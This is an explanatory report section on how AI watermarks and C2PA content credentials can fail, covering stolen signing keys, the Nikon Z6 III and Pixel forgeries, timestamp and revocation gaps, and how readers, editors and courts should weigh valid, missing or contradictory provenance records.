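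Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that attackers who have a good model that doesn't watermark its output don't need to remove a watermark, because they can use that model to generate new content instead. Watermarks are therefore most useful for content from people who use the big commercial services and aren't trying to hide it. That includes a lot of AI content, and much of what spreads by accident, but not content from the forgers with the most to hide.

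### How much did a person contribute?

Even a genuine watermark is weak evidence of who wrote a text. Anthropic's detector estimates the likelihood that Claude was involved in a text, and Anthropic says the detector can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press office that drafts its own press releases and uses Claude only to tidy, translate or format them. Those releases could still carry an AI mark.

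The strength of the watermark depends on how many words the model chose, which isn't the same as how much of the thinking it did:

| What happened | Words the model chose | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude writes an article from a one-line request | All of them | Watermark |
| Ana writes an article in Portuguese and Claude translates it | All of them | Watermark |
| Ana writes an article and Claude corrects the punctuation | Very few | Probably no watermark |
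| Claude supplies the argument and Ana writes it in her own words | None | No watermark |

In the green-list example, a text that a model wrote and a person half rewrote scored 3.3. A text in which a person wrote the first 100 tokens and a model wrote the other 100 would get the same score. The score comes from counting green tokens, so it can't show who had the idea, who wrote first, or whether the person checked any facts before publishing.

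## What happens when a signing key, device or validator fails?

People are less likely to question a wrong pass from a signature check than a doubtful score from a watermark detector. A wrong pass can happen in four main ways. An attacker can steal a private key and sign files with it, or trick an uncompromised device into signing a fake with a key that never leaves the device. A validator can accept a record that it should reject. An attacker can also break the signature algorithm and forge signatures without stealing a key.

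| Failure | What the forger needs | What the forger can pass off as genuine | Who can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | A copy of the private key | Any file, as the work of the key's owner | The certificate's issuer, by revoking it |
| Tricked device | A device with the flaw | Any picture the device will accept, as its own photograph | The manufacturer, with an update, and the issuer |
| Faulty validator | A file that the software misjudges | Whatever the software fails to question, but only to people who use it | The validator's developer |
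| Broken algorithm | The method and somebody's public key | Any file, as the work of anyone who relies on the algorithm | Everyone, by changing algorithms |

C2PA's threat model covers stolen keys, misused signing software, and an authority mistakenly issuing a signing key to a malicious party. In the last case, every check works as designed, but the forger is treated as a trusted signer.

### Stolen keys

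The clearest cases of key theft in cameras are from 2010 and 2011, when Canon and Nikon sold systems for checking whether a photograph had been altered since it was taken. In November 2010 the Russian software company ElcomSoft announced that its researcher Dmitry Sklyarov had extracted the secret keys from Canon cameras. ElcomSoft used them to make doctored pictures that Canon's verification kit accepted as original. In April 2011 it announced the same result for Nikon, after copying the private signing key from a Nikon camera.

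A copied key is more useful to a forger than a flawed camera, because the forger can use the key to sign any number of files on an ordinary computer. These signatures are valid, so an expert who examines them will find nothing wrong. ElcomSoft disclosed that it had copied Canon's and Nikon's keys. If a forger had copied them secretly, the companies would have had no reason to distrust the keys.

Manufacturers have since moved their keys into secure hardware. This seems to have helped, because neither of the two recent camera forgeries described below involved extracting the key.

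A forger who gets a certificate authority's private key can issue certificates in any name. In October 2026, Helme reported in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* recovering several private keys that belonged to the certificate authority eMudhra, including the numbers 4, 56 and 115. A secure key is an enormous random number, while keys this small can be guessed without breaking the algorithm. The incident concerned certificates for websites, but C2PA's trust list also depends on certificate authorities.

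### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in firmware version 2.00, mainly for media organisations and others who need their pictures to be trusted. Photographers had to register and apply for a certificate. Nobody stole a key from Nikon in 2025.

The flaw was in a camera feature that blends several exposures into one picture. The camera accepted an existing file as one of the exposures, even a file from a camera that had never signed anything, and signed the blend as its own photograph. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* explains that Adam Horshack, the photographer who found the flaw, didn't get around the camera's cryptography.

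- **27 August 2025:** Nikon releases the firmware. The signing service is technically a beta, but any owner who registers can use it.
- **3 September:** Horshack's report appears in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025). Horshack has made the camera sign a picture from a second Z6 III that has no certificate, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's public checking tool has accepted it.
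- **4 September:** Nikon confirms the problem.
- **5 September:** Nikon's suspension notice appears in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025).
- **Later in September:** Horshack gets the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. Nikon e-mails registered users that it will invalidate the certificates it has issued.
- **November:** Nikon revokes the certificate of Horshack's camera, according to Golaszewski and colleagues.
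- **2026:** Golaszewski and colleagues run the pug picture through two validators. Adobe's tool reports the signature as valid and a tool called Verifieddit reports it as invalid, but neither mentions the revocation.

The pug picture was a digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen. It is a better forgery than recapture can produce because it has no moiré pattern for an expert to find.

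PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reported in September that Nikon had revoked the certificates, but Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November. Nikon wrote in the e-mail, printed in full in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*, that the certificates "will be invalidated". So Nikon announced the revocation in September, and it probably took effect for Horshack's certificate in November.

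One detail that doesn't fit is PetaPixel's September report that Horshack's pictures failed if someone forced the validator to check for revocation. Nikon may have withdrawn the certificates in stages, or the forced check may have failed for another reason, such as getting no answer about the certificate's status. The published accounts don't establish which explanation is correct.

The suspension stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service, which then removed the certificate. A forger could avoid this by not connecting the camera. Nikon also switched off its own online verification for all its cameras, not only the Z6 III, according to heise's *Photo news*. Other validators kept accepting the forgeries because they didn't check for revocation by default. Horshack asked the developers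 of one widely used open-source tool to change that default.

Nikon promised to announce the service's return on its website, but had given no timetable when heise published *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. Golaszewski and colleagues' 2026 summary of the case does not mention a restart.

PetaPixel suggested that the camera could refuse to use unsigned files as exposures, or stop signing blended pictures altogether. C2PA's format would also have let the camera list the imported file as an ingredient of unknown provenance, as editing software does. The signed record would then have been accurate, but a reader who saw only "captured by a Nikon Z6 III" might still not have realized that the picture included a file of unknown origin.

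The heise columnist notes that the harm was probably small, since few people were using the system yet, and suggests that manufacturers test each other's firmware before release, even if this delays new cameras. The tests seem worth the delay, because readers see the same Content Credentials label whichever company's camera signed the picture, so one company's mistake makes readers trust all of them a little less.

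### Phones that an attacker controls

Buchanan's forgery on a Google Pixel in August 2026 also used a genuine key to sign a fake picture. Unlike the Nikon forgery, it also let Buchanan choose the statements that went with the picture, such as where the phone was.

Google tries to prevent this by checking a phone before certifying its keys. The check covers things like whether the phone started with the manufacturer's software and has the latest security update. An attacker who takes over the phone through a bug changes none of these, so the phone still passes and Google's servers still certify its keys.

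Updates eventually fix software bugs, but Buchanan argues that governments and phone-forensics companies stockpile unfixed ones, and that these organisations are the forgers a newspaper should worry about most. There are also cheap hardware attacks, which updates mostly cannot fix on phones already sold, although a Samsung update did stop one of Buchanan's attacks on a Samsung phone. The Pixel's camera app holds the highest assurance level that C2PA's conformance programme offers, so Buchanan was attacking the strongest kind of implementation.

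Buchanan also uploaded a forged video to YouTube, which labelled it as captured with a camera. The label disappeared the same day, presumably because someone at Google removed it by hand, which would fix only that one video.

### What an outside team found in the standard

Both of these forgeries began with a faulty device. In an April 2026 analysis, Golaszewski and colleagues, mostly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, examined whether the standard would work if everyone followed it. They studied version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and an early version of the conformance programme.

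As part of the work, the team did a formal analysis, describing the protocol mathematically and using software to search for ways it could go wrong. According to UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Talk* (2026), Golaszewski works with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer. A tool of this kind takes a description of who sends what to whom and works out the essentially different ways the exchange could go, assuming an attacker who can intercept and replace messages but can't break the cryptography. If one of them leaves the two ends with conflicting information, the design has a gap, however carefully a company implements it.

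The team judged C2PA against five goals. C2PA claims only two of them, and the team argues that any such system needs the other three.

| Goal | Does C2PA claim it? | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity: validators detect tampering with the record | Yes | Fails if the forger has a compromised key and the validator doesn't check for revocation |
| Weak file integrity: validators detect changes outside the exclusion range | Yes | Fails in the same way |
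| Timestamp agreement: the signing device and the validator agree on the time | No | Someone can replace the timestamp unnoticed |
| Validator consistency: validators with the same version and trust lists agree | No | Validators contradict each other |
| Strong file integrity: validators detect a change to any part of the file | No | Someone can change data in the exclusion range |

The team's overall verdict in April was that C2PA meets none of the five. For the first two, the failure is less serious than it sounds. In February, when the lab announced a talk on the same work, it credited C2PA with making assertions tamper-evident but called that goal too limited. The two statements are consistent if the verdict assumes a forger who already has a compromised key or device. A forger without one still can't rewrite Ana's record, but Horshack and Buchanan have shown that a forger could realistically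 have a compromised device.

**Timestamps.** The formal analysis showed that the signing device and the validator always agree on the assertions but not on the trusted timestamp. The cause is the order in which things happen. If S is the signature on Ana's record, t the time and a the time-stamping authority's private key, the timestamp T is:

T = (t, Sign(a, H(S), t))

The signature is created before the timestamp, so nothing in it refers to the timestamp. Anyone can therefore delete the timestamp, send the same hash to a timestamping authority again and attach the new timestamp. Both timestamps are genuine, and the tested validators showed the new date without warning that it might not be the original.

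An honest authority only stamps the current time, so restamping can move a date forward but not back. If Ana signed her flood picture in May and an opponent restamps a copy in June, the copy will look as though she signed it a month after the water went down. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest putting timestamped statements inside the signed data, where nobody can replace them without breaking the signature. This resembles the earlier of the two timestamps in Barker's method.

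C2PA makes revocation checks optional to protect privacy. The only check its specification allows is the Online Certificate Status Protocol, in which the validator asks the issuer about a particular certificate. The issuer then learns that somebody is looking at a file signed with that certificate. If a phone uses a new key for every photo, the request could identify a single picture.

The team answers that C2PA forbids the method that would protect readers better, a certificate revocation list, which names all the certificates that an issuer has withdrawn. A validator can download the whole list and search it privately, so the issuer learns nothing about the file. The argument is good, but a system that issues one certificate per photo could produce very long lists. NCC Group's *privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* discusses the team's findings,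 including weak revocation, alongside a study of the risks that C2PA poses to journalists and activists, because a security gap can also undo a privacy protection.

The team found other files besides the pug picture on which tools disagreed about whether the image was valid, or even whether it was AI-generated. It attributes the disagreements to missing information, such as which version of the specification a record follows, and to rules that let validators ignore malformed fields. When the newspaper checks Ana's picture, a "valid" result therefore depends partly on which validation website the editor uses.

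The team changed the GPS position in one of its own photos from Google's Pixel 10 Pro. The signature still passed because the phone had put the position in the exclusion range, which the signature doesn't cover. A validator called ProofMode Verify displayed the false location with no warning. C2PA allows such exclusions partly so that people can remove a location later to protect themselves. The team proposes handling removals with additional signatures instead, so that readers can tell a removed location from a replaced one.

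An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later because its credentials had expired, although nobody had changed the file. The team points out that US rules require officials to keep election records for 22 months, so the image became unverifiable well before the end of that period.

Golaszewski and colleagues say that C2PA's conformance programme relies largely on what companies report about their own products, and that nobody examines the source code or tests what the products do. The programme also set no security requirements for validators, which may explain how two conforming validators can disagree. A place on C2PA's list of products therefore gives a buyer less assurance than a security audit would.

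The team reports that version 2.3 of the specification and Google's Pixel 10 Pro incorporated some of its suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of its concerns. In its threat model, C2PA describes the security work as ongoing and expects that later versions will have to correct mistakes, which is a partial defence.

*How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) describes an attack that uses the exclusion range, the part of a file left out of the signed hash. Buchanan photographed a lottery ticket and had the record signed and timestamped, but the exclusion range covered the entire file, so the hash included none of its data. After the draw, Buchanan edited the winning numbers into the picture. The signature and timestamp both still passed, and the record appeared to prove that the ticket showed the winning numbers hours before anyone knew them.

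Unlike restamping, this can make a picture look older than it is. The time-stamping authority correctly confirmed when the signature existed, but the signature didn't cover the picture. None of the validators Buchanan could find flagged anything unusual.

A validator could easily reject a file that is excluded in full. It is much harder to decide whether a smaller exclusion is harmless. Some file formats need one because they contain checksums that change when software inserts the manifest. Buchanan recommends that C2PA list exactly which parts of each format a signer may exclude and require validators to enforce the list.

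### Revoking a certificate condemns honest pictures too

Even if every validator checked for revocation, the issuer would still face a hard choice about whether to revoke a certificate, because it covers every picture signed with its key, genuine or not.

Suppose a news agency's camera signs 10,000 pictures in a year under one certificate. Someone copies the key in October, and the agency finds out in December. If the pictures have no trusted timestamps, a validator can't distinguish a real picture taken in March from a forgery made in November and dated March. The agency must either leave the certificate valid, which lets the forgeries pass validation, or revoke it, which makes all 10,000 real pictures fail.

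Trusted timestamps greatly reduce this damage. The thief can get timestamps too, but only with dates after the theft. Validators can therefore keep accepting pictures timestamped before October and reject the rest. C2PA designed its system with this in mind and says that timestamps allow revocation to apply to only some of a certificate's signatures. Validators would still reject the agency's genuine pictures from October to December.

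The agency also has to know when the key was stolen. If it sets the cut-off date too late, it accepts forgeries, and if it sets it too early, it rejects genuine pictures. A careful thief leaves no evidence of the date. If ElcomSoft had kept its results to itself, neither Canon nor Nikon could have named a safe cut-off date.

The Z6 III's flaw was there from the first day, so any picture the service had ever signed could have been a forgery, and timestamps couldn't have established a date before which pictures were safe. Nikon told its customers that their existing credentials "cannot be used as proof of provenance". It acknowledged that the photographers who lost them were the first to try the feature. They lost credentials for only about nine days of pictures.

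Giving each photo its own certificate, as the Pixel 10 does, reduces the damage because the issuer can withdraw one without affecting the others. Apple can do the same for a single reference image. But someone first has to work out which photos are fake. Buchanan's forgery had a certificate from Google, as real Pixel photos do, so Google could revoke only the forgeries it knew about unless it chose to distrust every photo from the affected phones.

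Certificates that expire quickly limit how long a thief can use a stolen key, but they also make timestamps essential. C2PA's claim that validators can check a record indefinitely, whatever later happens to the certificate, is true only if the signer got a timestamp while the certificate was still valid. Short expiry also helps only if the system enforces it. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore, a service for signing software, that let an attacker turn a single stolen login token into permanent signing access.

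Developers have a practical reason to leave revocation checks off. If the issuer's server doesn't answer, the software has to either accept a certificate that may be bad or reject one that is probably good. GraalVM's *eMudhra certificate compromise*, an advisory for developers whose programs might trust the weak certificates, lists revocation checking as one of three remedies but warns that missing revocation data can make legitimate connections fail. It also warns that some programs store their list of trusted authorities at build time, so updating the system doesn't change it. A C2PA validator built this way would keep trusting an authority that C2PA had removed.

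Canon's new C2PA service for news organisations, which began in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in May, has included trusted timestamps from the start (Canon, 2026). It also issues the certificates and checks a picture's history. If someone extracts a key from one of these cameras, as ElcomSoft did with older Canon cameras in 2010, Canon will still be able to vouch for the pictures it timestamped before the theft.

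### When the algorithm breaks

Revoking certificates does not help if the signature algorithm itself is broken. Signatures are only secure if it is infeasible to forge them from the public key. If someone finds a practical way to do that, they can forge signatures for any public key of that kind without compromising anyone's certificate.

How far the damage spreads depends on who uses the algorithm:

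- If a camera's certificate uses it, a forger can sign pictures as that camera.
- If a certificate authority uses it, a forger can issue new certificates in the name of any product.
- If a time-stamping authority uses it, a forger can make timestamps for any date. The cut-off that separates honest pictures from forgeries then stops working as well.

Signatures can also fail because the hash function is broken. In the milder case, an attacker can create two pictures with the same hash, but has to prepare both in advance, get the harmless one signed and then swap in the other. In the worse case, the attacker can make a different file that matches the hash of a picture Ana has already signed, so her signature would also verify for a picture she had never seen.

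Version 2.2 of the C2PA specification permits ECDSA, RSA-PSS and Ed25519 signatures, and SHA-256 and its longer variants for hashing. All three signature types rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. C2PA's threat model for version 2.0 treats quantum attacks as out of scope.

This question became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, are withholding their methods, and say there is no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms, so the statement does not show whether C2PA's are among them.

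The companies say the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. That reassurance covers ML-DSA, the newer of the two algorithms that Apple uses to sign reference images, but not C2PA's records, because none of the three kinds of signature that C2PA permits in version 2.2 belongs to those standards. Three days earlier, eight companies, including C2PA participants Amazon, Google and Microsoft, called for a faster move to the post-quantum standards, according to Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

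Moving C2PA to post-quantum signatures such as ML-DSA would take longer than changing the specification, because authorities would have to issue new certificates and developers would have to update every validator. Old validators can't check the new signatures. An ML-DSA signature takes up a few thousand bytes, compared with 64 for the shortest ECDSA signature that C2PA allows, but this adds little to a photograph that takes up millions. Cameras would be harder to update because their keys are in security chips. If a chip can't run the new algorithm, the owner may need a new camera.

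Already signed pictures are easier to protect, if someone acts before the signature algorithm fails. An archive can get a new timestamp for an old file, including its manifest and original timestamp, from an authority that uses a post-quantum algorithm. If the old algorithm fails later, the new timestamp shows that the record existed while forging it was still infeasible. One timestamp over a list of hashes can cover a whole archive.

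The method depends on getting a new timestamp before a forger can exploit the weakness, and outsiders can't know how long they have. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that the weaknesses have always existed and that other researchers may have found them too. Ana could get a new timestamp for her flood picture today if she kept the original file.

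## What should a reader conclude from a valid, missing or contradictory record?

A valid record doesn't prove that a picture is real, because a forger can steal a signing key or trick a camera. It can still be strong evidence that the picture is real, and a missing record is sometimes evidence that it's fake. How much either should count depends on how often real pictures carry valid records and how often fakes do.

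### How far a record should move a reader

Suppose a newspaper receives 1,000 pictures, 900 real and 100 fake, and 5% of the real pictures and 0.1% of the fakes have valid camera credentials. These numbers are invented for illustration.

Before checking any records, an editor should be 90% confident that a given picture is real. Of 1,000 such pictures, an average of 45 real ones and 0.1 fakes have credentials, so an editor who finds a credential can be 99.8% confident (45 out of 45.1). The other 855 real pictures and 99.9 fakes have none, so an editor who finds no credential should still be 89.5% confident. A missing credential barely changes the editor's confidence because only 5% of the real pictures have one.

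The general rule, known as Bayes' rule, is easiest to use with odds:

odds after checking = odds before × (share of real pictures with this result ÷ share of fakes with this result)

Before checking, the odds are 9 to 1 that the picture is real. Finding a credential multiplies them by 0.05 ÷ 0.001 = 50, which raises them to 450 to 1. Finding no credential multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.999, which lowers them to about 8.6 to 1.

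| Invented case | Real pictures with a credential | Fakes with a credential | Confidence with a credential | Confidence without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few cameras sign, and forgers rarely succeed | 5% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 89.5% |
| Most cameras sign, and forgers rarely succeed | 80% | 0.1% | Over 99.9% | 64% |
| Few cameras sign, and forgers often succeed | 5% | 10% | 82% | 90.5% |

If most real pictures arrive signed, an unsigned one deserves some suspicion, although it still has a 64% chance of being real. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is therefore right to call a C2PA manifest "evidence of provenance when present" but not to call it "silent when absent".

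In the third case, a valid credential makes the picture less credible, because fakes are twice as likely as real pictures to have one. This can happen even if most fakes are unsigned, as long as forgers sign a larger share of their pictures than honest photographers do, which is easiest while few photographers sign. A camera flaw like Nikon's could therefore reduce the value of credentials more now than it would once most cameras sign.

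The result also depends on the editor's initial estimate. An editor who receives a picture of a disputed event from an unknown account might start at 50%. In the first case, a credential would raise that to 98%, and its absence would lower it to 49%. In the second case, the absence of a credential would lower it to 17%.

The rates also have to describe pictures that reached the editor by the same route. Suppose 80% of real pictures start with a credential, but this picture came through a social network that strips 90% of credentials. Only 8% of real pictures from that network would still have one, so a missing credential should lower the editor's confidence only to about 89%. An editor who forgot about the stripping would wrongly lower it to 64%.

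### A valid manifest that contradicts a watermark

Sometimes an editor will find two records that disagree about the same file. Nemecek and colleagues deliberately made such files in an experiment published in March 2026. They generated 500 pictures with the image model Stable Diffusion XL and hid Meta's 256-bit Pixel Seal watermark in each one. They counted the watermark as present if the detector read more than 75% of the bits correctly. On average, it read 99.9% correctly in marked pictures and 50% in unmarked ones, the rate expected from guessing.

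They then signed two versions of each marked picture. In one manifest they recorded that an AI model had created the picture, and in the other they recorded only an edit in "PhotoEditor/2.0" and left out the source type field. Both signatures were valid, and the researchers didn't need to steal a key or break any cryptography.

The Content Authenticity Initiative's public checking tool, which doesn't look for watermarks, gave three different results for the same picture, depending only on its manifest. It found no credential when the manifest was missing, identified the picture as AI-generated when the manifest was accurate, and showed a human edit with no mention of AI when the manifest was misleading.

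Their solution is to check both records and compare the results:

| | No AI watermark found | AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| **No valid manifest** | No evidence from either record | Evidence that AI was involved, with no further history |
| **Valid manifest** | Only the signer's account to go on | Consistent if the manifest discloses AI, contradictory if it doesn't |

The joint check classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 2,000 with contradictory records. Before signing 1,500 of these, the researchers compressed them, cropped and resized them, or simulated a screenshot of them. The watermark survived every time, with at least 90% of its bits correct.

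The perfect score is limited evidence, because the 3,500 images were seven versions of the same 500 pictures and the researchers controlled both the signing and the detection. They knew which watermark to look for, whereas a newspaper would need access to a detector for each company's watermark. The test also covered only images and only one watermark. The researchers point out that if compression had destroyed a weaker watermark, the misleading manifest would have been the only evidence left, which they consider more dangerous than a contradiction.

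They also signed with their own certificates instead of ones from a trusted authority, so the public tool flagged the issuer as unrecognised. A certificate from a trusted authority would remove that warning but wouldn't make the record more accurate.

A more serious gap is that the test included no real photographs. Suppose someone copies an AI watermark onto Ana's picture, and another person crops the picture in legitimate editing software that signs the result. The joint check would find an AI watermark and a valid manifest that doesn't mention AI. Nemecek and colleagues call a file like this an "authenticated fake", even though Ana's picture shows a real flood.

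The check also looks only for the source-type code for fully AI-generated content. A manifest that correctly recorded a small AI edit to a photograph would use a different code, so the check could treat it as a contradiction. Accepting the other AI codes would fix this.

A contradiction therefore needs explaining, but it doesn't show which record is wrong, and both may be accurate. In the earlier example of the flood screenshot, a model made the picture and an editing program later cropped it, as its manifest recorded. An editor who finds a contradiction should ask for the file as it was before the last signed edit, and find out who had it.

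### Which combinations deserve high confidence

Young and colleagues studied combinations of records more broadly, using a hypothetical company that generates and signs content on its own secure servers, watermarks it, and stores its fingerprint. Databases connect the watermark and the fingerprint to the stored manifest. They listed the combinations of results that a validator could get after various attacks and errors, and found 60.

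| Level of confidence | Combinations | Typical situation |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | The file exactly matches a signed record |
| Low | 10 | A watermark leads to a record, but the file has changed |
| Lowest | 18 | Only a fingerprint connects the file to a record |
| No conclusion | 12 | Nothing usable connects the file to a record |

In 16 of the 20 high-confidence combinations, the file still has its manifest and matches it. In the other four, the manifest is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file exactly. So the watermark can restore high confidence if a social network removes the manifest and changes nothing else, but not if the network also recompresses the picture.

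Young and colleagues expect most files to lead to no conclusion until C2PA is more common, so the 20 combinations do not mean that a third of pictures deserve high confidence. "High confidence" here means only that the file is the one the signer signed and that nobody has changed the signer's statements. Young and colleagues vouch for the accuracy of those statements only when Microsoft is the signer and both generation and signing happened online.

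Young and colleagues' procedure stops as soon as it finds an attached manifest that matches the file. If Nemecek and colleagues' misleading pictures were signed with a trusted certificate, they would pass with high confidence before anyone looked for a watermark. Young and colleagues' list of 60 cases, which they say isn't exhaustive, doesn't include a matching manifest alongside a watermark that leads to a different record. Checking for a watermark even when the manifest passes would be safer.

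### Making real pictures look fake

Young and colleagues also examined reversal attacks that work even when every record is accurate. For example, an attacker can use an AI tool to erase a lamp post from a real photograph of a flood. The tool's manifest correctly records a small AI edit, but a website that shows only an "AI" label will mislead its visitors.

Another attack in the study removes an AI picture's manifest and watermark, then uses a stolen certificate to sign it as a camera photograph. This works until someone reports the theft and the lists of trusted signers are updated.

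In a third attack, someone changes the date in a photograph's unsigned metadata to make a current disaster look like an old one. This works on websites that display unsigned metadata as if it were as reliable as signed information.

The attacker can also leave Ana's photograph unaltered. They give it to an image generator, ask for something similar, and run the new picture through an AI detector, which correctly identifies it as synthetic. They then present that result as proof that Ana's photograph is fake. Better detection would make this attack more convincing. Young and colleagues argue that only a digital signature on the original gives trustworthy protection against such claims.

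According to WITNESS's *Reclaiming trust together* (2026), false claims that real footage of atrocities is fake have become a dominant threat in the conflicts that the organisation documents.

If public tools show only high-confidence results, as Young and colleagues recommend, and leave less certain ones to forensic investigators, most readers won't see misleading watermark results. They will also see no result for most real pictures, and how they interpret its absence is partly a psychological question.

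### How people read credentials and labels

In an early experiment, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, showed 595 people in the US and UK a Twitter-like feed. The participants rated how much they trusted the pictures and videos and how accurate the accompanying claims seemed. They then saw the same feed with provenance information based on the C2PA standard and rated everything again.

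Provenance information often made people more sceptical of deceptive posts, especially when it revealed that someone had combined several pictures. But it also made some judgments of honest posts less accurate. People trusted posts less when the records were incomplete or invalid, even when the content was honest. Feng and colleagues concluded that people confuse the credibility of the record with the credibility of the content.

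This is the same mistake as trusting Ana's picture less because a social network damaged its manifest. Changing the label's wording or icon made no significant difference in the experiment, so better labels alone may not prevent this mistake.

Labels can also affect how people judge posts that don't have one. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, surveyed 1,354 people about news posts that combined true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. AI labels made people less likely to believe both true and false claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with unlabelled human-made images. Participants seem to have used the label to judge the claim, although it only described how the picture was made.

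Misinformation warnings have a similar side effect. When only some posts have warnings, people find the others more credible, which researchers call the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. The same paper describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles, and most social media feeds are such a mixture.

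*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes an experiment on a representative sample of British adults, half of whom saw a text labelled as AI-generated. The label lowered the text's perceived accuracy but had limited broader effects. Earlier experiments, mostly on volunteers from online panels, gave mixed results.

Audio labels may have less effect on accuracy. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark the parts of 20 recordings that sounded artificial. A label saying that a recording came from a trusted origin had no overall effect on their accuracy, though the study is too small to rule out a moderate one. With the label, people spent an average of 32 seconds less on each recording, which might mean that they listened less carefully. They also detected fully synthetic speech less often than they would have by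 guessing, which left many of them with little to rely on except the label.

Even an accurate label may need an explanation. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises a study by Li and Lu in which news organisations gave different reasons for using AI-generated images. People responded better when the reason was protecting someone's privacy than when it was saving money, but they still trusted the organisation less than when it used photographs.

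### Innocent reasons for a missing record

The simplest reason for a missing record is that the camera couldn't make one. According to 小寺, Sony's PXW-Z300, the first camcorder to support C2PA, came out only in 2025, and broadcasters can't film all their news with such cameras. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (2025) reports that one camera maker planned to offer the feature only to selected media outlines, which would have to buy a separate licence. A person filming on an old phone doesn't have that option. Pictures that start with a record also often lose it before they reach the reader.

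Some people leave the record out because it could expose them. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, launched in July 2026, works through seven such scenarios. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, quotes the one about a documentary filmmaker. She installs editing software that supports C2PA because her distributors require it, and enters her name and email address during setup. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports. Later she films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise, and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, not knowing that her name is in the file.

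The filmmaker could have turned the setting off if she had known about it. WITNESS describes another risk that is harder to avoid. Someone who collects many files by the same photographer can combine their times, locations and device details into a record of the photographer's movements, even if no single file reveals much. Governments could also require people to attach their identity before publishing, which WITNESS says would need no change to C2PA's specifications.

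C2PA warns in its assessment of possible harms, which World Privacy Forum quotes, that governments could use digital certificates issued to citizens to suppress speech or persecute journalists. C2PA lets people remove some sensitive information from a manifest, but admits in the same assessment that the removed information "may still be accessible" in some cases.

Paquin (2026), one of Young's co-authors, considers how to protect photographers without giving up signatures. *Privacy for C2PA signers* describes a photographer who documents human rights abuses and wants to disclose only which news agency they work for. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify the photographer either, because a court or government might force it to reveal the name. The paper sets out methods, ranging from pseudonyms to full anonymity, that would let the agency vouch for a picture without knowing which of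 its photographers took it.

This kind of protection would help agency photographers more than bystanders, who have no agency to vouch for them. The World Privacy Forum warns that C2PA can penalise the people who made the content by treating a missing or broken record as a sign of untrustworthiness. It quotes C2PA display guidance that describes a break in a file's history as "something unknown or untrusted".

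A reader can avoid this penalty by using the signing rate for each kind of photographer. Suppose 80% of professionals sign their pictures but only 5% of bystanders do, with the other assumptions from the newspaper example unchanged. A missing credential should then lower confidence in a professional's picture to 64%, but in a bystander's only to 89.5%. Applying the professional rate to everyone would be most unfair to people with old phones and people in danger, who are often the only witnesses to an event.

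### What a court does with a record

A US federal court can admit a photograph without a cryptographic record. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the photographer can testify that she was there and that the picture shows what she saw. An anonymous photographer can't do this without giving up their anonymity, so a signed record matters more when the only evidence is a file from an unknown source.

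Two other rules, in force since December 2017, let a written certification replace a live witness on some technical points. Rule 902(14) lets a qualified person certify that data copied from a device or file matches the original, usually because the two have the same hash. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, if a qualified person certifies that the system produces accurate results. The other side must get notice and a fair chance to challenge the certification.

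A file's hash fits the first of these rules well. A camera's signed manifest is more complicated, because someone has to vouch for the accuracy of the whole signing system. If the picture came from a Nikon Z6 III, the opposing lawyer would bring up the flaw and could also cite Golaszewski and colleagues' warning against using C2PA as legal evidence for now.

Certification deals only with authenticity, so the other side can still object that a statement in the record is hearsay, which broadly means an out-of-court statement offered as proof that it is true. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map marker wasn't hearsay if Google Earth had placed and labelled it automatically from GPS coordinates. A marker placed and labelled by hand would have been hearsay. By the same reasoning, a time that Ana's camera recorded automatically should be easier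 to admit than a caption she typed. C2PA's separate lists of created and gathered assertions could help a court tell statements by machines from statements by people.

After a court admits the evidence, a jury still decides how much weight to give it. Jurors may make the same mistake as the participants in Feng and colleagues' experiment and treat a valid record as proof that the scene happened as shown, or a damaged one as proof of forgery.

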